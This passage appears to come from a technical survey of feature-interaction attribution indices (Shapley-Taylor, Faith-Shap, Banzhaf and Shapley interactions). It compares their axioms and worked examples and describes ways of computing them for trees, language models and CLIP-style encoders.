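$$I_{ST}(v,S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } s < \ell, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\ell}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{t}^{-1} \Delta_S v(T) & \text{if } s = \ell. \end{cases}$$

Groups with more than $\ell$ features have no score. The formula gives the Shapley values when $\ell = 1$ and the Möbius coefficients when $\ell = n$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for explaining single predictions, presents it as the generalisation of the Shapley value to subsets.

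The second line also comes from a random order of arrival. We measure the joint effect of a group of size $\ell$ at the moment its first member arrives, so the context is the features that precede *all* of its members. (The chaining index uses the moment when the last member arrives.) In "not very good" with $\ell = 2$, the two pairs that include the first word to arrive have nothing before them, so their joint effects are Möbius coefficients. The remaining pair has the first word as its context. If "not" arrives first, the pair scores are 0 for "not" and "very", −8 for "not" and "good", and 1 for "very" and "good". These add up to −7, and the single-word scores of 0, 0 and 4 bring the total to −3, the model's score for the phrase.

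Every order gives the same total, so the average over orders does too. Each pair is the remaining pair in a third of the orders, which gives final scores of −0.33, −8.33 and 1.67. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* points out that the total would still be right if some orders were more likely than others, so getting the right total doesn't depend on treating the features symmetrically.

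The axioms are linearity, dummy, symmetry, interaction efficiency and interaction distribution. Interaction efficiency requires

$$\sum_{1 \le s \le \ell} I(v,S) = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

Interaction distribution requires that, in a unanimity game $u_T$, every proper subset of $T$ with fewer than $\ell$ features scores zero, so that an effect of a large group never appears in the score of a group smaller than $\ell$.

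These axioms determine every score in the unanimity game on $T$. If $T$ has fewer than $\ell$ features, only $T$ itself can have a nonzero score, and interaction efficiency makes that score 1. If $T$ has $t \ge \ell$ features, only its subsets of size $\ell$ can have nonzero scores. These scores are equal by symmetry and sum to 1 by interaction efficiency, so each is $1/\binom{t}{\ell}$. Linearity extends the result to all games.

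The Shapley-Taylor index is named after a Taylor expansion of the multilinear extension $g$ along the diagonal of the cube, from the empty corner to the full one. The terms below order $\ell$ are derivatives at the empty corner, and the remainder gives the scores for groups of size $\ell$. The Banzhaf indices are the coefficients of an expansion around the centre of the same cube.

Because the expansion starts from the empty corner, the smaller groups' scores depend only on the empty context. With $\ell = 2$, "not" has a score of zero because the model outputs zero for "not" alone. Fumagalli and colleagues analysed a sentiment model's response to "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and found that "but" lowered the score when it was the only word present. Its Shapley value was still positive, because "but" had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". With $\ell =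 2$, Shapley-Taylor would give "but" a negative single score and put its positive effects into the pairs, so the single scores alone would be misleading about what "but" does in the sentence.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues argue that interaction distribution favours groups of the maximum size too much. They instead obtain Faith-Shap from a least-squares fit, as they do with Faith-Banzhaf. The scores are the coefficients of the polynomial of degree $\ell$ that minimises the weighted squared error, where a coalition $S$ has the weight

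$$\mu(S) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)} \quad (1 \le s \le n-1), \qquad \mu(\emptyset) = \mu(N) = \infty.$$

They prove that a fitted index satisfies interaction efficiency if and only if the empty and the full coalition both have infinite weight. Among indices that come from such a fit, Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null version of the dummy axiom and interaction efficiency. (Without the requirement of a fit, the four axioms would also allow Shapley-Taylor.) In terms of Möbius coefficients,

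$$I_{FS}(v,S) = m(S) + \sum_{T \supset S,\; t > \ell} c_{s,t}\, m(T), \qquad c_{s,t} = (-1)^{\ell-s} \binom{\ell}{s} \binom{t-1}{\ell}\, \frac{s}{\ell+s}\, \binom{t+\ell-1}{\ell+s}^{-1}.$$

For "good" in the three-word phrase with $\ell = 2$, this is $4 - \tfrac13 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot (-1) = 4.17$. The fitted polynomial matches the full phrase's score of −3 exactly and is off by 1/6 on each of the six partial phrases. The Faith-Banzhaf fit is off by 1/8 on each of the eight coalitions.

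On longer inputs, the two fits weight coalition sizes very differently. With 100 features, the Faith-Shap fit gives all single-feature coalitions together about 25 times as much weight as all 50-feature coalitions together. In the Faith-Banzhaf fit, single-feature coalitions have almost no weight.

For groups of the maximum size, Faith-Shap belongs to the cardinal-probabilistic family. The probability $x$ that each other player is present follows a beta distribution, which for pairs has the density $6x(1-x)$. Values near one half are more likely than under the Shapley interaction index, but $x$ still varies, whereas the Banzhaf index fixes it at one half. The Faith-Shap score of a pair therefore lies between its Shapley and Banzhaf scores in any unanimity game.

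Smaller groups don't have this property. In $u_{123}$ with $\ell = 2$, each pair scores 1/2. The three pairs add up to 1.5, so each single feature must score −1/6 to bring the total down to 1. These scores are negative even though no feature lowers the output of this game, so Faith-Shap, like Faith-Banzhaf, violates the monotonicity axiom for single features.

### The four indices side by side

The following table shows how much a Möbius coefficient $m(T)$ counts towards the score of a pair inside $T$, with $\ell = 2$.

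| Extra features in $T$ | Banzhaf | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/10 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | 1/66 | 1/26 |

If a model has no interactions among three or more features, only the first row matters and all four indices agree on every pair. The scores of single features can still differ, because the Banzhaf and Shapley indices add half of each pair's coefficient to the score of each feature in the pair, and the other two indices don't.

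For "not very good" the scores are:

| Words | Banzhaf | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −4.25 | −4.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| very | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 |
| good | 0.75 | 0.67 | 4 | 4.17 |
| not, very | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| not, good | −8.5 | −8.5 | −8.33 | −8.5 |
| very, good | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| *Sum of the single words* | −2.75 | −3 | 4 | 4.5 |
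| *Sum of all six scores* | −10.25 | −10.5 | −3 | −3 |

The pair scores are nearly the same in every column, and the interaction between "not" and "good" is dominant under all four indices. The scores for single words differ between indices. "Not" has the largest Banzhaf and Shapley values in magnitude, but its Shapley-Taylor score is zero.

In the last two columns, each word's own score plus half the score of each pair that contains it equals the word's Shapley value. For "not", Shapley-Taylor gives $0 + \tfrac12(-0.33 - 8.33) = -4.33$ and Faith-Shap gives $0.17 + \tfrac12(-0.5 - 8.5) = -4.33$. This always holds, because dividing every group's score equally among its members preserves the interaction index's linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency properties, and the Shapley value is the only value with all four. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap can therefore be seen as two ways of splitting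 each Shapley value into a part that belongs to the feature alone and a part that it shares with others.

The next table extends a comparison by Tsai and colleagues. It assumes that $\ell$ is at least 2 and smaller than $n$.

| Property | Banzhaf | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, dummy, symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recursive axiom | yes | yes | no | no |
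| Generalised 2-efficiency | yes | no | no | no |
| Efficiency (single features only) | no | yes | no | no |
| Interaction efficiency | no | no | yes | yes |
| Interaction distribution | no | no | yes | no |
| All scores are coefficients of one fit | no | no | no | yes |
| No negative weights on contexts | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Scores don't depend on $\ell$ | yes | yes | no | no |

An index with interaction efficiency must depend on $\ell$. If the single scores added up to $v(N)$ when $\ell = 1$ and stayed the same when $\ell = 2$, the pair scores would have to add up to zero in every game, even in $u_{12}$, where the pair produces all the value. Under Faith-Shap, for example, the score of "good" moves from 0.67 to 4.17 and then to 4 as $\ell$ rises from 1 to 3. Tsai and colleagues see this as an advantage because the explanation adapts to the groups the user wants to see.

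### Eleven people on one task

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices in their game of 11 people. Each pair's poor cooperation now costs $p$ instead of 0.2, so a group of $s \ge 2$ people is worth $s - p\binom{s}{2}$. They argue that a sensible explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about $-p$. With $\ell = 2$, the indices give:

| Index | One person, $p = 0.1$ | Pair, $p = 0.1$ | One person, $p = 0.2$ | Pair, $p = 0.2$ |
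|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.51 | −0.114 | 0.009 | −0.214 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.114 | 1.08 | −0.214 |

The pair scores differ because the indices weight the smallest contexts differently. With nobody else present, the joint effect of a pair is $2 - p$, because the two need each other to do the task at all. With one other person, it is $-1 - p$, because either of the two is then enough. With two or more others, it is $-p$. The score of a pair is therefore $-p + 2a - b$, where $a$ is the weight on the context with nobody else and $b$ is the total weight on contexts with one other person.

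Under the Banzhaf index, $a$ is 1/512 and $b$ is 9/512, which lowers the score by only 0.014. The Shapley interaction index sets both weights to 1/10, which adds 0.1 to the score and cancels the whole effect when $p = 0.1$. Shapley-Taylor sets $a$ to 2/11 and $b$ to 9/55, which adds 0.2 and makes the score positive. Faith-Shap adds only 0.009.

A pair's joint effect is negative in 511 of the 512 contexts, so the Banzhaf index has the right sign and the Shapley-Taylor score of 0.1 is hard to defend as a summary. The Shapley-Taylor scores are even worse for $p = 0.2$, where a group of six is worth 3 but every person and every pair has a score of zero. These scores satisfy interaction efficiency only because all 11 people together happen to be worth zero.

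The Banzhaf index does less well for single people, because its scores are misleading when added up. For a group of six with $p = 0.2$ and a true worth of 3, the single and pair scores add up to −3.15 with the Banzhaf index, −1.5 with the Shapley interaction index, and 2.86 with Faith-Shap. A person's Banzhaf value of 0.009 already includes their poor cooperation with the others, so adding the pair scores counts it again.

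Their second example has increasing returns. Eleven members of a family can each manage a wind turbine that earns 3. Building $x$ turbines costs $x + 2\log(x+1)$, except that a single turbine costs nothing because the family already owns one. (The paper's formula for the family's income has a sign error, but its numbers follow from this cost.) The Banzhaf index of a pair is 0.09, which reflects the falling cost per turbine. The Shapley interaction index is −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor is −0.29, because both give more weight to the free first turbine, which makes adding a second expensive by comparison. Tsai and colleagues write that only the two Banzhaf-type indices detect the positive interaction, but their table gives Faith-Shap 0.07.

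Both games were designed with an exception at the smallest group sizes and regular behaviour elsewhere, which favours an index that gives small groups almost no weight. If the exception were at medium sizes instead, the Banzhaf index would be the most sensitive to it.

### Should interaction scores add up to the output?

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* argues for interaction efficiency with the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each $x_i$ is 1 if the feature is present. One would expect each feature to score 1 and the three pairs to share $c$. Shapley-Taylor does this, giving each pair $c/3$. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both give each pair $c/2$, for a total of $3c/2$.

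In the unanimity game on $n$ features, the Shapley scores of all pairs add up to $n/2$, although the output is 1. The Banzhaf scores add up to $n(n-1)/2^{n-1}$, which is 1.5 for three features but 0.18 for ten. So no fixed factor would turn either set of scores into shares of the output.

One could try to restore the total by subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its members. In the example, this leaves each single feature with $1 + \tfrac{c}{3} - \tfrac{c}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{c}{6}$. (The paper prints $1 - \tfrac{c}{3}$, which doesn't restore the total.) The result is negative when $c$ is above 6, even though every feature only raises the output, and the paper counts this against the Shapley interaction index. But Faith-Shap gives the same scores here, $1 - \tfrac{c}{6}$ for each feature and $\tfrac{c}{2}$ for each pair, and it satisfies interaction efficiency. The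 objection is therefore to moving part of a three-way effect down to single features, which interaction efficiency doesn't prevent.

The paper's other main example is a majority vote. With three voters, the pairwise Shapley interaction indices are all zero and the index of all three is −2, which the paper calls "non-intuitive". As the number of voters increases, the sum of the indices over all groups grows in magnitude and alternates in sign, while the outcome of the vote stays at 1. The Banzhaf index follows the same pattern, with totals of −0.5 for three voters, 2.9 for five and −5.6 for seven.

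*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* explains how game theorists defend these scores. They see an interaction index as extra information about how the players' contributions depend on each other, not as a way to share out the worth. The single values already distribute the worth among the players, so it would make no sense to pay them again as pairs. On this view, the −2 means that the arrival of the third voter changes the joint effect of the other two from 1 to −1.

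The strange totals for the Banzhaf index come from adding up the indices without their factors. In the expansion of $g$ around the centre of the cube, each group's index is multiplied by $x_i - \tfrac12$ for each feature $i$ in the group. Leaving out these factors amounts to setting every $x_i$ to $\tfrac32$, so the total (including the index of the empty set) is the expected output when each feature is present with probability 150%. For "not very good" this is −10.875. Because that probability is impossible, we can't learn anything about the model from this total, and its growth isn't evidence that the individual scores are wrong. With the correct factors of $\pm\tfrac12$, the indices of all groups reproduce every output exactly.

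This answers the objection that the scores are unstable, but not the practical concern behind it. Tsai and colleagues argue that a fixed total gives scores a natural meaning as contributions to the output, and few readers of an explanation will multiply the scores by $\pm\tfrac12$. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* also accepts that machine learning differs from dividing a payoff. In machine learning, the aim is often to split a model's behaviour into direct effects and interaction effects, so it makes sense for a pair to have its own part.

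Even so, interaction efficiency is a weak guarantee. With 11 features and $\ell = 2$, it places a single condition on 66 scores, involving only the complete and the empty input. As the 11-player game shows, scores can meet this condition and still describe the inputs in between badly. Faith-Shap is accurate for the group of six mainly because of the fit. Faith-Banzhaf, which doesn't satisfy interaction efficiency, comes even closer, with a score of 3.02 when we include its constant of −0.24.

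### Choosing an index

Splitting one prediction into parts requires Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, for instance, expresses word-pair scores as fractions of the total change in a sentiment model's output. The negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" accounts for 0.778 of the change. Banzhaf scores don't generally add up to the total change, so dividing one by that total wouldn't give its share.

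Of these two, Faith-Shap is better if the scores should also predict the output for other subsets of the features. Shapley-Taylor is better if a single feature's score should be its effect in isolation. Shapley-Taylor may therefore suit the study of drug combinations, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists among the applications where joint effects are central. Most patients take only a few of the drugs under study, so realistic contexts include few other drugs.

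The Shapley interaction index suits someone who already reports Shapley values and wants to add information about pairs without changing those values. It also gives the complete input a reasonable weight when texts are long.

The Banzhaf index is the natural choice for finding features that interact in most contexts, for example when searching a training set for redundant examples, where a half-sized set is as realistic as a full one. It is the only one of the four indices whose scores add up when two features merge, so a pair's score depends less on how the input is divided into features. Its single values and pair scores measure different things, so anyone who reports both should warn readers not to add them.

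## How is it computed for real models, and what have experiments shown?

Computing the Banzhaf interaction index exactly takes $2^n$ runs of the model, one for every subset of the $n$ features. That is 8 runs for "not very good" and about a million for a text of 20 words. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, 20 words take about three hours and 30 words take about four months.

Computing the indices after the runs takes little computation. The procedure goes through the features one at a time and replaces each pair of entries in the table of scores that differ only in that feature with their average and their difference. At the end, the table contains the index of every group, because each index is a difference over the features in the group and an average over all the others. Thies and colleagues use exhaustive evaluation for up to 25 features, which takes up to 33.6 million scores for one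 input. Inputs with more features need an estimate or a shortcut.

### Estimating every group from one sample

Because the index weights all $2^n$ scores equally apart from their signs, it is $2^s$ times the average signed score, and we can estimate that average from a random sample. Draw $m$ coalitions $R_1, \dots, R_m$ by flipping a fair coin for each feature, run the model on each, and compute

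$$\hat I_B(v,S) = \frac{2^s}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (-1)^{s - |S \cap R_i|}\, v(R_i).$$

Suppose the sample for "not very good" is "not", "good", "not … good" and "very good". For the pair "not" and "good", the third score is added and the other three are subtracted, so the estimate is $\tfrac44(0 - 4 - 4 - 6) = -14$, while the true index is −8.5. Such estimates are correct on average, but four runs are far too few.

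Only the signs depend on $S$, so the same runs can be used for every group. Thies and colleagues call this maximum sample reuse. They credit Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia with introducing it for single players, and note that *SHAP-IQ* extended it to interactions.

If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, each term in the sum is at most $2^s$ in magnitude after multiplication, so the standard error is at most $2^s/\sqrt{m}$ regardless of input length.

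| Group size | Largest standard error with 10,000 runs | Runs that guarantee 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 640,000 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10,240,000 |

The index of a group of $s$ features can be as large as $2^s$, so the error is the same fraction of that maximum for every group size. This helps little in practice, because an index of 0.1 for five features can't be distinguished from zero when the error is 0.32. Weak interactions are also estimated no more precisely than strong ones. With 100 random subsets of "not very good", the standard error is 0.90 for "not" and "good", whose index is −8.5, and 1.24 for "not" and "very", whose index is only −0.5.

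The Shapley interaction index is harder to estimate in this way. Thies and colleagues show that the variance for a given group is at most $4^s/m$ if we draw each coalition in proportion to its weight in that group's index. For the Banzhaf index, we can do this for every group by flipping fair coins, but for the Shapley interaction index the right distribution depends on the group, so a single sample can't suit every group. If we instead draw all coalition sizes equally often, their formula bounds the variance for pairs by $58/m$ with 20 features and $223/m$ with 100. The Banzhaf bound with fair coins is $16/m$ in both cases.

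Subtracting a constant from every score can make the estimates more precise without extra model runs. Suppose a classifier's output always stays between 0.90 and 1.00. No pair can then have an index larger than 0.2 in magnitude, but with 10,000 runs the standard error is about 0.04, because the estimator multiplies the full scores. Subtracting 0.95 from every score leaves all the indices unchanged and reduces the error to at most 0.002. Subtracting a good approximation of the model should help even more, provided that we know the approximation's own interactions.

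### Exact indices for decision trees

Decision trees are the natural choice for such an approximation because we can calculate their indices without sampling. Many models for tabular data, such as those trained with the XGBoost library, are already sums of trees, so we can calculate their indices without approximating the model first.

Take a tree under baseline masking and look at one of its leaves. The masked input reaches the leaf only if certain features $R$ are present and certain others $L$ are absent. If the leaf's output is $c$, its contribution to the index of $S$ is

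$$c \cdot \frac{(-1)^{|S \cap L|}}{2^{|L| + |R| - s}}$$

when every feature in $S$ belongs to $L$ or $R$, and zero otherwise. The denominator is the same as in the comparison with the Shapley interaction index, where all of $S$ had to be present. The sign is negative when an odd number of the features in $S$ have to be absent. Adding up the leaves gives the index of the tree, and by linearity we can add up the trees.

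The sentiment model for "not very good" is a tree that splits first on "good", then "not", then "very". Its nonzero leaves are 4 and 6, reached only when "not" is absent, and −4 and −3, reached only when it is present. Each path involves all three words, so the denominator for a pair is 2, and the index of "not" and "good" is $(-4 - 6 - 4 - 3)/2 = -8.5$.

Thies and colleagues derive this formula as one case of a general result that covers ten indices, including Shapley-Taylor and both faithful ones. Their algorithm passes over the tree once for each group. A competing approach converts the tree into Walsh-Fourier coefficients, and a tree of depth $d$ can have up to $4^d$ of them. On nine datasets, the new algorithm was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast, except for some groups of three in trees of depth 3.

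*Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, from May 2026, also covers Banzhaf interactions but masks features differently. When a feature is missing, it follows both branches of a split and weights them by the share of the training examples that went each way. Let $r$ be a leaf's contribution to the output when all features are missing. Each feature $j$ that becomes present multiplies this contribution by a factor $q_j$, which is zero if the input fails one of the feature's splits on the path. Because the score is a product, the joint effect is a product too, and so is its average over independent coin flips. If $M$ is the set of features on the path and contains $S$, the leaf's contribution to the Banzhaf index is

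$$r \prod_{j \in S} (q_j - 1) \prod_{j \in M \setminus S} \frac{1 + q_j}{2}.$$

For example, suppose a leaf has an output of 8 and its path splits on two features, each of which sends half the training examples towards the leaf. Then $r = 2$ and both factors are 2, so the leaf contributes $2 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 2$ to the pair's index. Computing the joint effect directly also gives $8 - 4 - 4 + 2 = 2$.

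For the weighted index, $(1+q_j)/2$ becomes $1 - p + pq_j$. Averaging over $p$ gives the Shapley interaction index, and eight values of $p$ are enough to reach the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The Banzhaf index needs only $p = 1/2$, so it should be faster still, but the reported speeds are all for Shapley quantities. On 12 XGBoost models, pairwise Shapley interactions were computed 4 to 58 times as fast as with the older TreeSHAP algorithm on the same kind of processor. The version built into XGBoost also returns Shapley scores. This way of masking can give two trees different explanations even when they compute the same function.

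### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

Language and image models aren't trees, but we can train trees to imitate their outputs on masked inputs. The method that Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, ProxySHAP, has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ coalitions and run the model on each.
2. Train an XGBoost model $\hat v$ to predict the score from the list of features that are present.
3. Compute the indices of $\hat v$ exactly from its leaves.
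4. If it is worthwhile, estimate the indices of the remaining errors, $v - \hat v$, with the sampling formula and add them.

Because the index is linear, the indices of $\hat v$ and of the errors add up to the indices of $v$. The sampling error in step 4 depends on the size of the trees' errors instead of the size of the scores. In "not very good", the best quadratic fit is off by 0.125 on every subset. If we used it as the approximation, estimating the index of "not" and "good" from 100 random subsets would give a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.90.

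Without the correction, the result is biased whenever the trees don't fit the model perfectly. The correction removes this bias but brings back the factor $2^s$, which can add more error through noise than the correction removes. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction helped most for pairs and small inputs, and it could make the estimates for larger groups worse even with many runs. For groups of up to $k$ features, the correction is recommended when there are fewer than 30 features or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For Banzhaf interactions, the correction was even less useful as the number of features grew. The variance bounds don't explain this, since they grow more slowly with $n$ for the Banzhaf index than for the Shapley interaction index.

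The main experiments cover 54 datasets. The explained models include DistilBERT, a small language model, on 14-word film reviews; image classifiers with 14 to 25 image regions; networks that classify molecules; and tabular models with up to 1,776 features. Error is the sum of squared errors in the estimated indices divided by the sum of squares of the true ones. In comparisons that included both Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, ProxySHAP generally had a lower error than its competitors, often by several orders of magnitude.

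For tabular data with more than 25 features, however, the explained models were themselves boosted trees, which favours a method that fits boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the advantage remains for the other kinds of model. With more than 1,000 features, the method did much better with 2,000 trees of depth 3 than with XGBoost's default of 100 trees of depth 6. A polynomial with pair terms was sometimes a better approximation than trees, but it becomes impractical with many features, since 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs.

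The open-source library shapiq includes most of the competing methods and precomputed games for testing, but not all of its methods handle the Banzhaf index. KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits a weighted regression, supports both Shapley and Banzhaf interactions. The library's permutation sampling works only for the Shapley interaction index.

### Searching for a few large interactions

A text of 1,000 words has about 166 million groups of three, so even listing all their scores is impractical. *SPEX* assumes that most Walsh-Fourier coefficients are close to zero and looks for the few that are not. Since a group's coefficient is its Banzhaf index divided by $(-2)^s$, the assumption means that few groups have a Banzhaf index that is large relative to $2^s$.

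The search runs the model on chosen masks and combines the outputs into sums of many coefficients. If nearly all coefficients are close to zero, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient. To find out which group it belongs to, we can switch feature $i$ between present and absent in every mask. The sum changes sign if $i$ is in the group and stays the same if it isn't, so a series of such switches identifies the members. The small coefficients make some of the signs wrong, and *SPEX* corrects these errors with a decoding algorithm of the kind used to recover messages from noisy communication channels. Each large coefficient then gives a Banzhaf index after a single multiplication, whereas the Shapley interaction index of a group also needs the coefficients of larger groups.

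This method works for inputs of about 1,000 features, while earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20. On three datasets with long texts, the recovered interactions reconstructed a language model's outputs up to 20% more accurately than single-feature scores did. But the search requires tens of thousands of model runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of model runs with a second assumption. They observe that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a large group interacts, smaller groups inside it tend to interact as well. In "not very good", for example, the three words have a nonzero index together, and so do all the pairs and single words. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the important interactions from the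 trees. Trees are good at finding hierarchical interactions because they add one feature at a time and choose each for its immediate benefit. They would have trouble with three words that had an effect only as a trio. On four datasets, ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs 20% better than single-feature scores while using a tenth of the runs that the original search needs.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate indices, particularly for large groups. Because a group contributes only $I_B(v,S)^2/4^s$ to the variance of the outputs, completely missing a group of five features with an index of 1 increases an explanation's average squared error by only about 0.001. The 20% figures support the claim that interactions matter for predicting masked outputs, but they say little about the precision of any particular score. Thies and colleagues measured that precision directly and found larger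 errors for ProxySPEX than for their own method. (ProxySPEX reports the indices of the fitted trees and doesn't correct for the difference between the trees and the model.)

### Explaining matches between images and captions

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* applies the weighted index to CLIP and its relatives SigLIP and SigLIP-2, using a thousand pairs of images and captions. Each model converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers and outputs how similar the lists are. The features are the caption's words, or pieces of words, and the image's square patches. The smaller version of CLIP divides an image into 49 patches, and the larger one divides it into 196.

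FIxLIP fits a quadratic polynomial to the similarity between masked images and masked captions, where each feature is present with probability $p$. The polynomial's pair coefficients are the weighted Banzhaf indices.

The model processes the image and the text separately and compares them only at the end. Because each feature is masked independently, we can mask the image and the text separately too, then score every masked image against every masked caption. A hundred of each give 10,000 scores. These scores aren't independent, and for estimating the error of a fit they are equivalent to somewhere between 50 and 10,000 independent ones. Reusing the masked images and captions this way made the model runs more than 20 times as fast and the whole explanation about 5 times as fast. It isn't known whether the weights for Shapley interactions can be separated in the same way.

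The larger version of CLIP with a 30-token caption has 25,425 pairs of features, so FIxLIP normally keeps only the 72 features with the largest single scores and fits their 2,556 pairs. This could discard features that an interaction method is supposed to find. In "not very good", for example, the word "good" has a small single score but belongs to the strongest pair.

One test uses the explanation to choose which patches and words to keep for the highest similarity and which for the lowest, at every possible size, and then runs the model on these selections. FIxLIP separated the high and low selections better than two methods that assign single scores from the model's gradients or attention. It also did better than XCLIP, which scores pairs of a word and a patch but leaves out single effects and pairs within the image or the text. As expected, $p = 0.7$ worked better when less than half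 of the input was missing, and $p = 0.3$ when more than half was missing. The test used the thousand image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, so the results may not carry over to captions that fit their images poorly.

Another test measures how well the explanation ranks randomly masked inputs by similarity. The competing methods reached a rank correlation of about 0.5. FIxLIP did best when the test masks used the same $p$ as the fit, which is partly to be expected because the fit minimises the error on such masks. An explanation fitted with $p = 0.7$ also did well on masks drawn with $p = 0.3$, and much better than one fitted with 0.3 did on masks drawn with 0.7. Shapley interactions performed well on average across the masks, which helps anyone who doesn't know in advance how much of the input will be missing.

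At small budgets, trees again do better than the polynomial. With 72 features, the quadratic fit has 2,629 coefficients, so 1,000 ordinary model runs can't determine them. Thies and colleagues repeated the test of keeping and removing features on 200 image-caption pairs with between 1,000 and 100,000 runs, and ProxySHAP outperformed both the original fit and ProxySPEX. The residual correction made the computation take about ten times as long without improving the result.

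### Banzhaf and Shapley interactions on the same task

FIxLIP can also use Shapley interactions, which allows a direct comparison with Banzhaf interactions. To compare them, *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* combines four photographs into one picture and uses the names of one to four of the objects as the caption. A good explanation should connect "banana" positively to the patches that show the banana and negatively to those that show the tractor. The score is the share of the total interaction strength between words and patches that has the expected sign, averaged over 500 inputs.

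| Method | Smaller CLIP, 1 object | Smaller CLIP, 4 objects | Larger CLIP, 1 object | Larger CLIP, 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Grad-ECLIP (gradients) | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Banzhaf interactions, $p = 0.3$ | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
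| Banzhaf interactions, $p = 0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Banzhaf interactions, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The largest difference is between single scores and pair scores. With four objects, a single score for each patch can't show which word the patch belongs to, and every single-score method falls below 0.45.

The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf matters much less. On the smaller model, Shapley interactions are 0.02 to 0.03 ahead of the ordinary Banzhaf index and about level with $p = 0.7$. On the larger model, the ordinary Banzhaf index is ahead by 0.02 to 0.05. The Banzhaf versions used about 2.1 million scores per explanation, while the Shapley version used about 131,000. These numbers were chosen to give similar running times, so the test is fair to someone choosing a method, but it doesn't show which index would do better with equally precise estimates. These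 results give no general reason to prefer either index.

XCLIP scores highest whenever the caption names more than one object, although it did poorly at selecting which features to keep. This test considers only word-patch pairs, which are all that XCLIP models, while predicting the similarity of a masked input also requires the effects of single words and patches and of pairs within the caption or within the image.

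The test also assumes that the model connects each word to the right object. If CLIP confused a husky with a cat, an accurate explanation would show the confusion and score lower. With the same explanation method, SigLIP-2 scored higher than CLIP (0.90 against 0.83 for one object in the smaller versions). Perhaps SigLIP-2 distinguishes objects better, its behaviour is easier to approximate with pairs, or both.

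### From masked outputs to the model's reasoning

In one FIxLIP example, the strongest interaction connects the text token "doll" with an image patch where the word "dollar" is printed. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* suggests that the model may be right for the wrong reasons. A map that scores each token and patch separately could easily miss this connection, but the explanation is still a hypothesis about how the model works. The index depends only on the outputs for masked inputs, so two models with the same outputs get the same scores even if they compute those outputs in different ways. To check whether CLIP relies on the printed word, one could replace "dollar" in the image with an unrelated word of the same size, or look for the relevant computation inside the network.

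On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers require combining several facts, the interactions that *SPEX* found matched human annotations. This agreement makes the explanations plausible, but it does not establish that they describe the model's reasoning, because a model can reach an answer in a way that no annotator would mark. Testing whether the scores help people find errors or decide when to trust a model requires observing people as they use them. The FIxLIP paper leaves such a study of its own explanations to future work.
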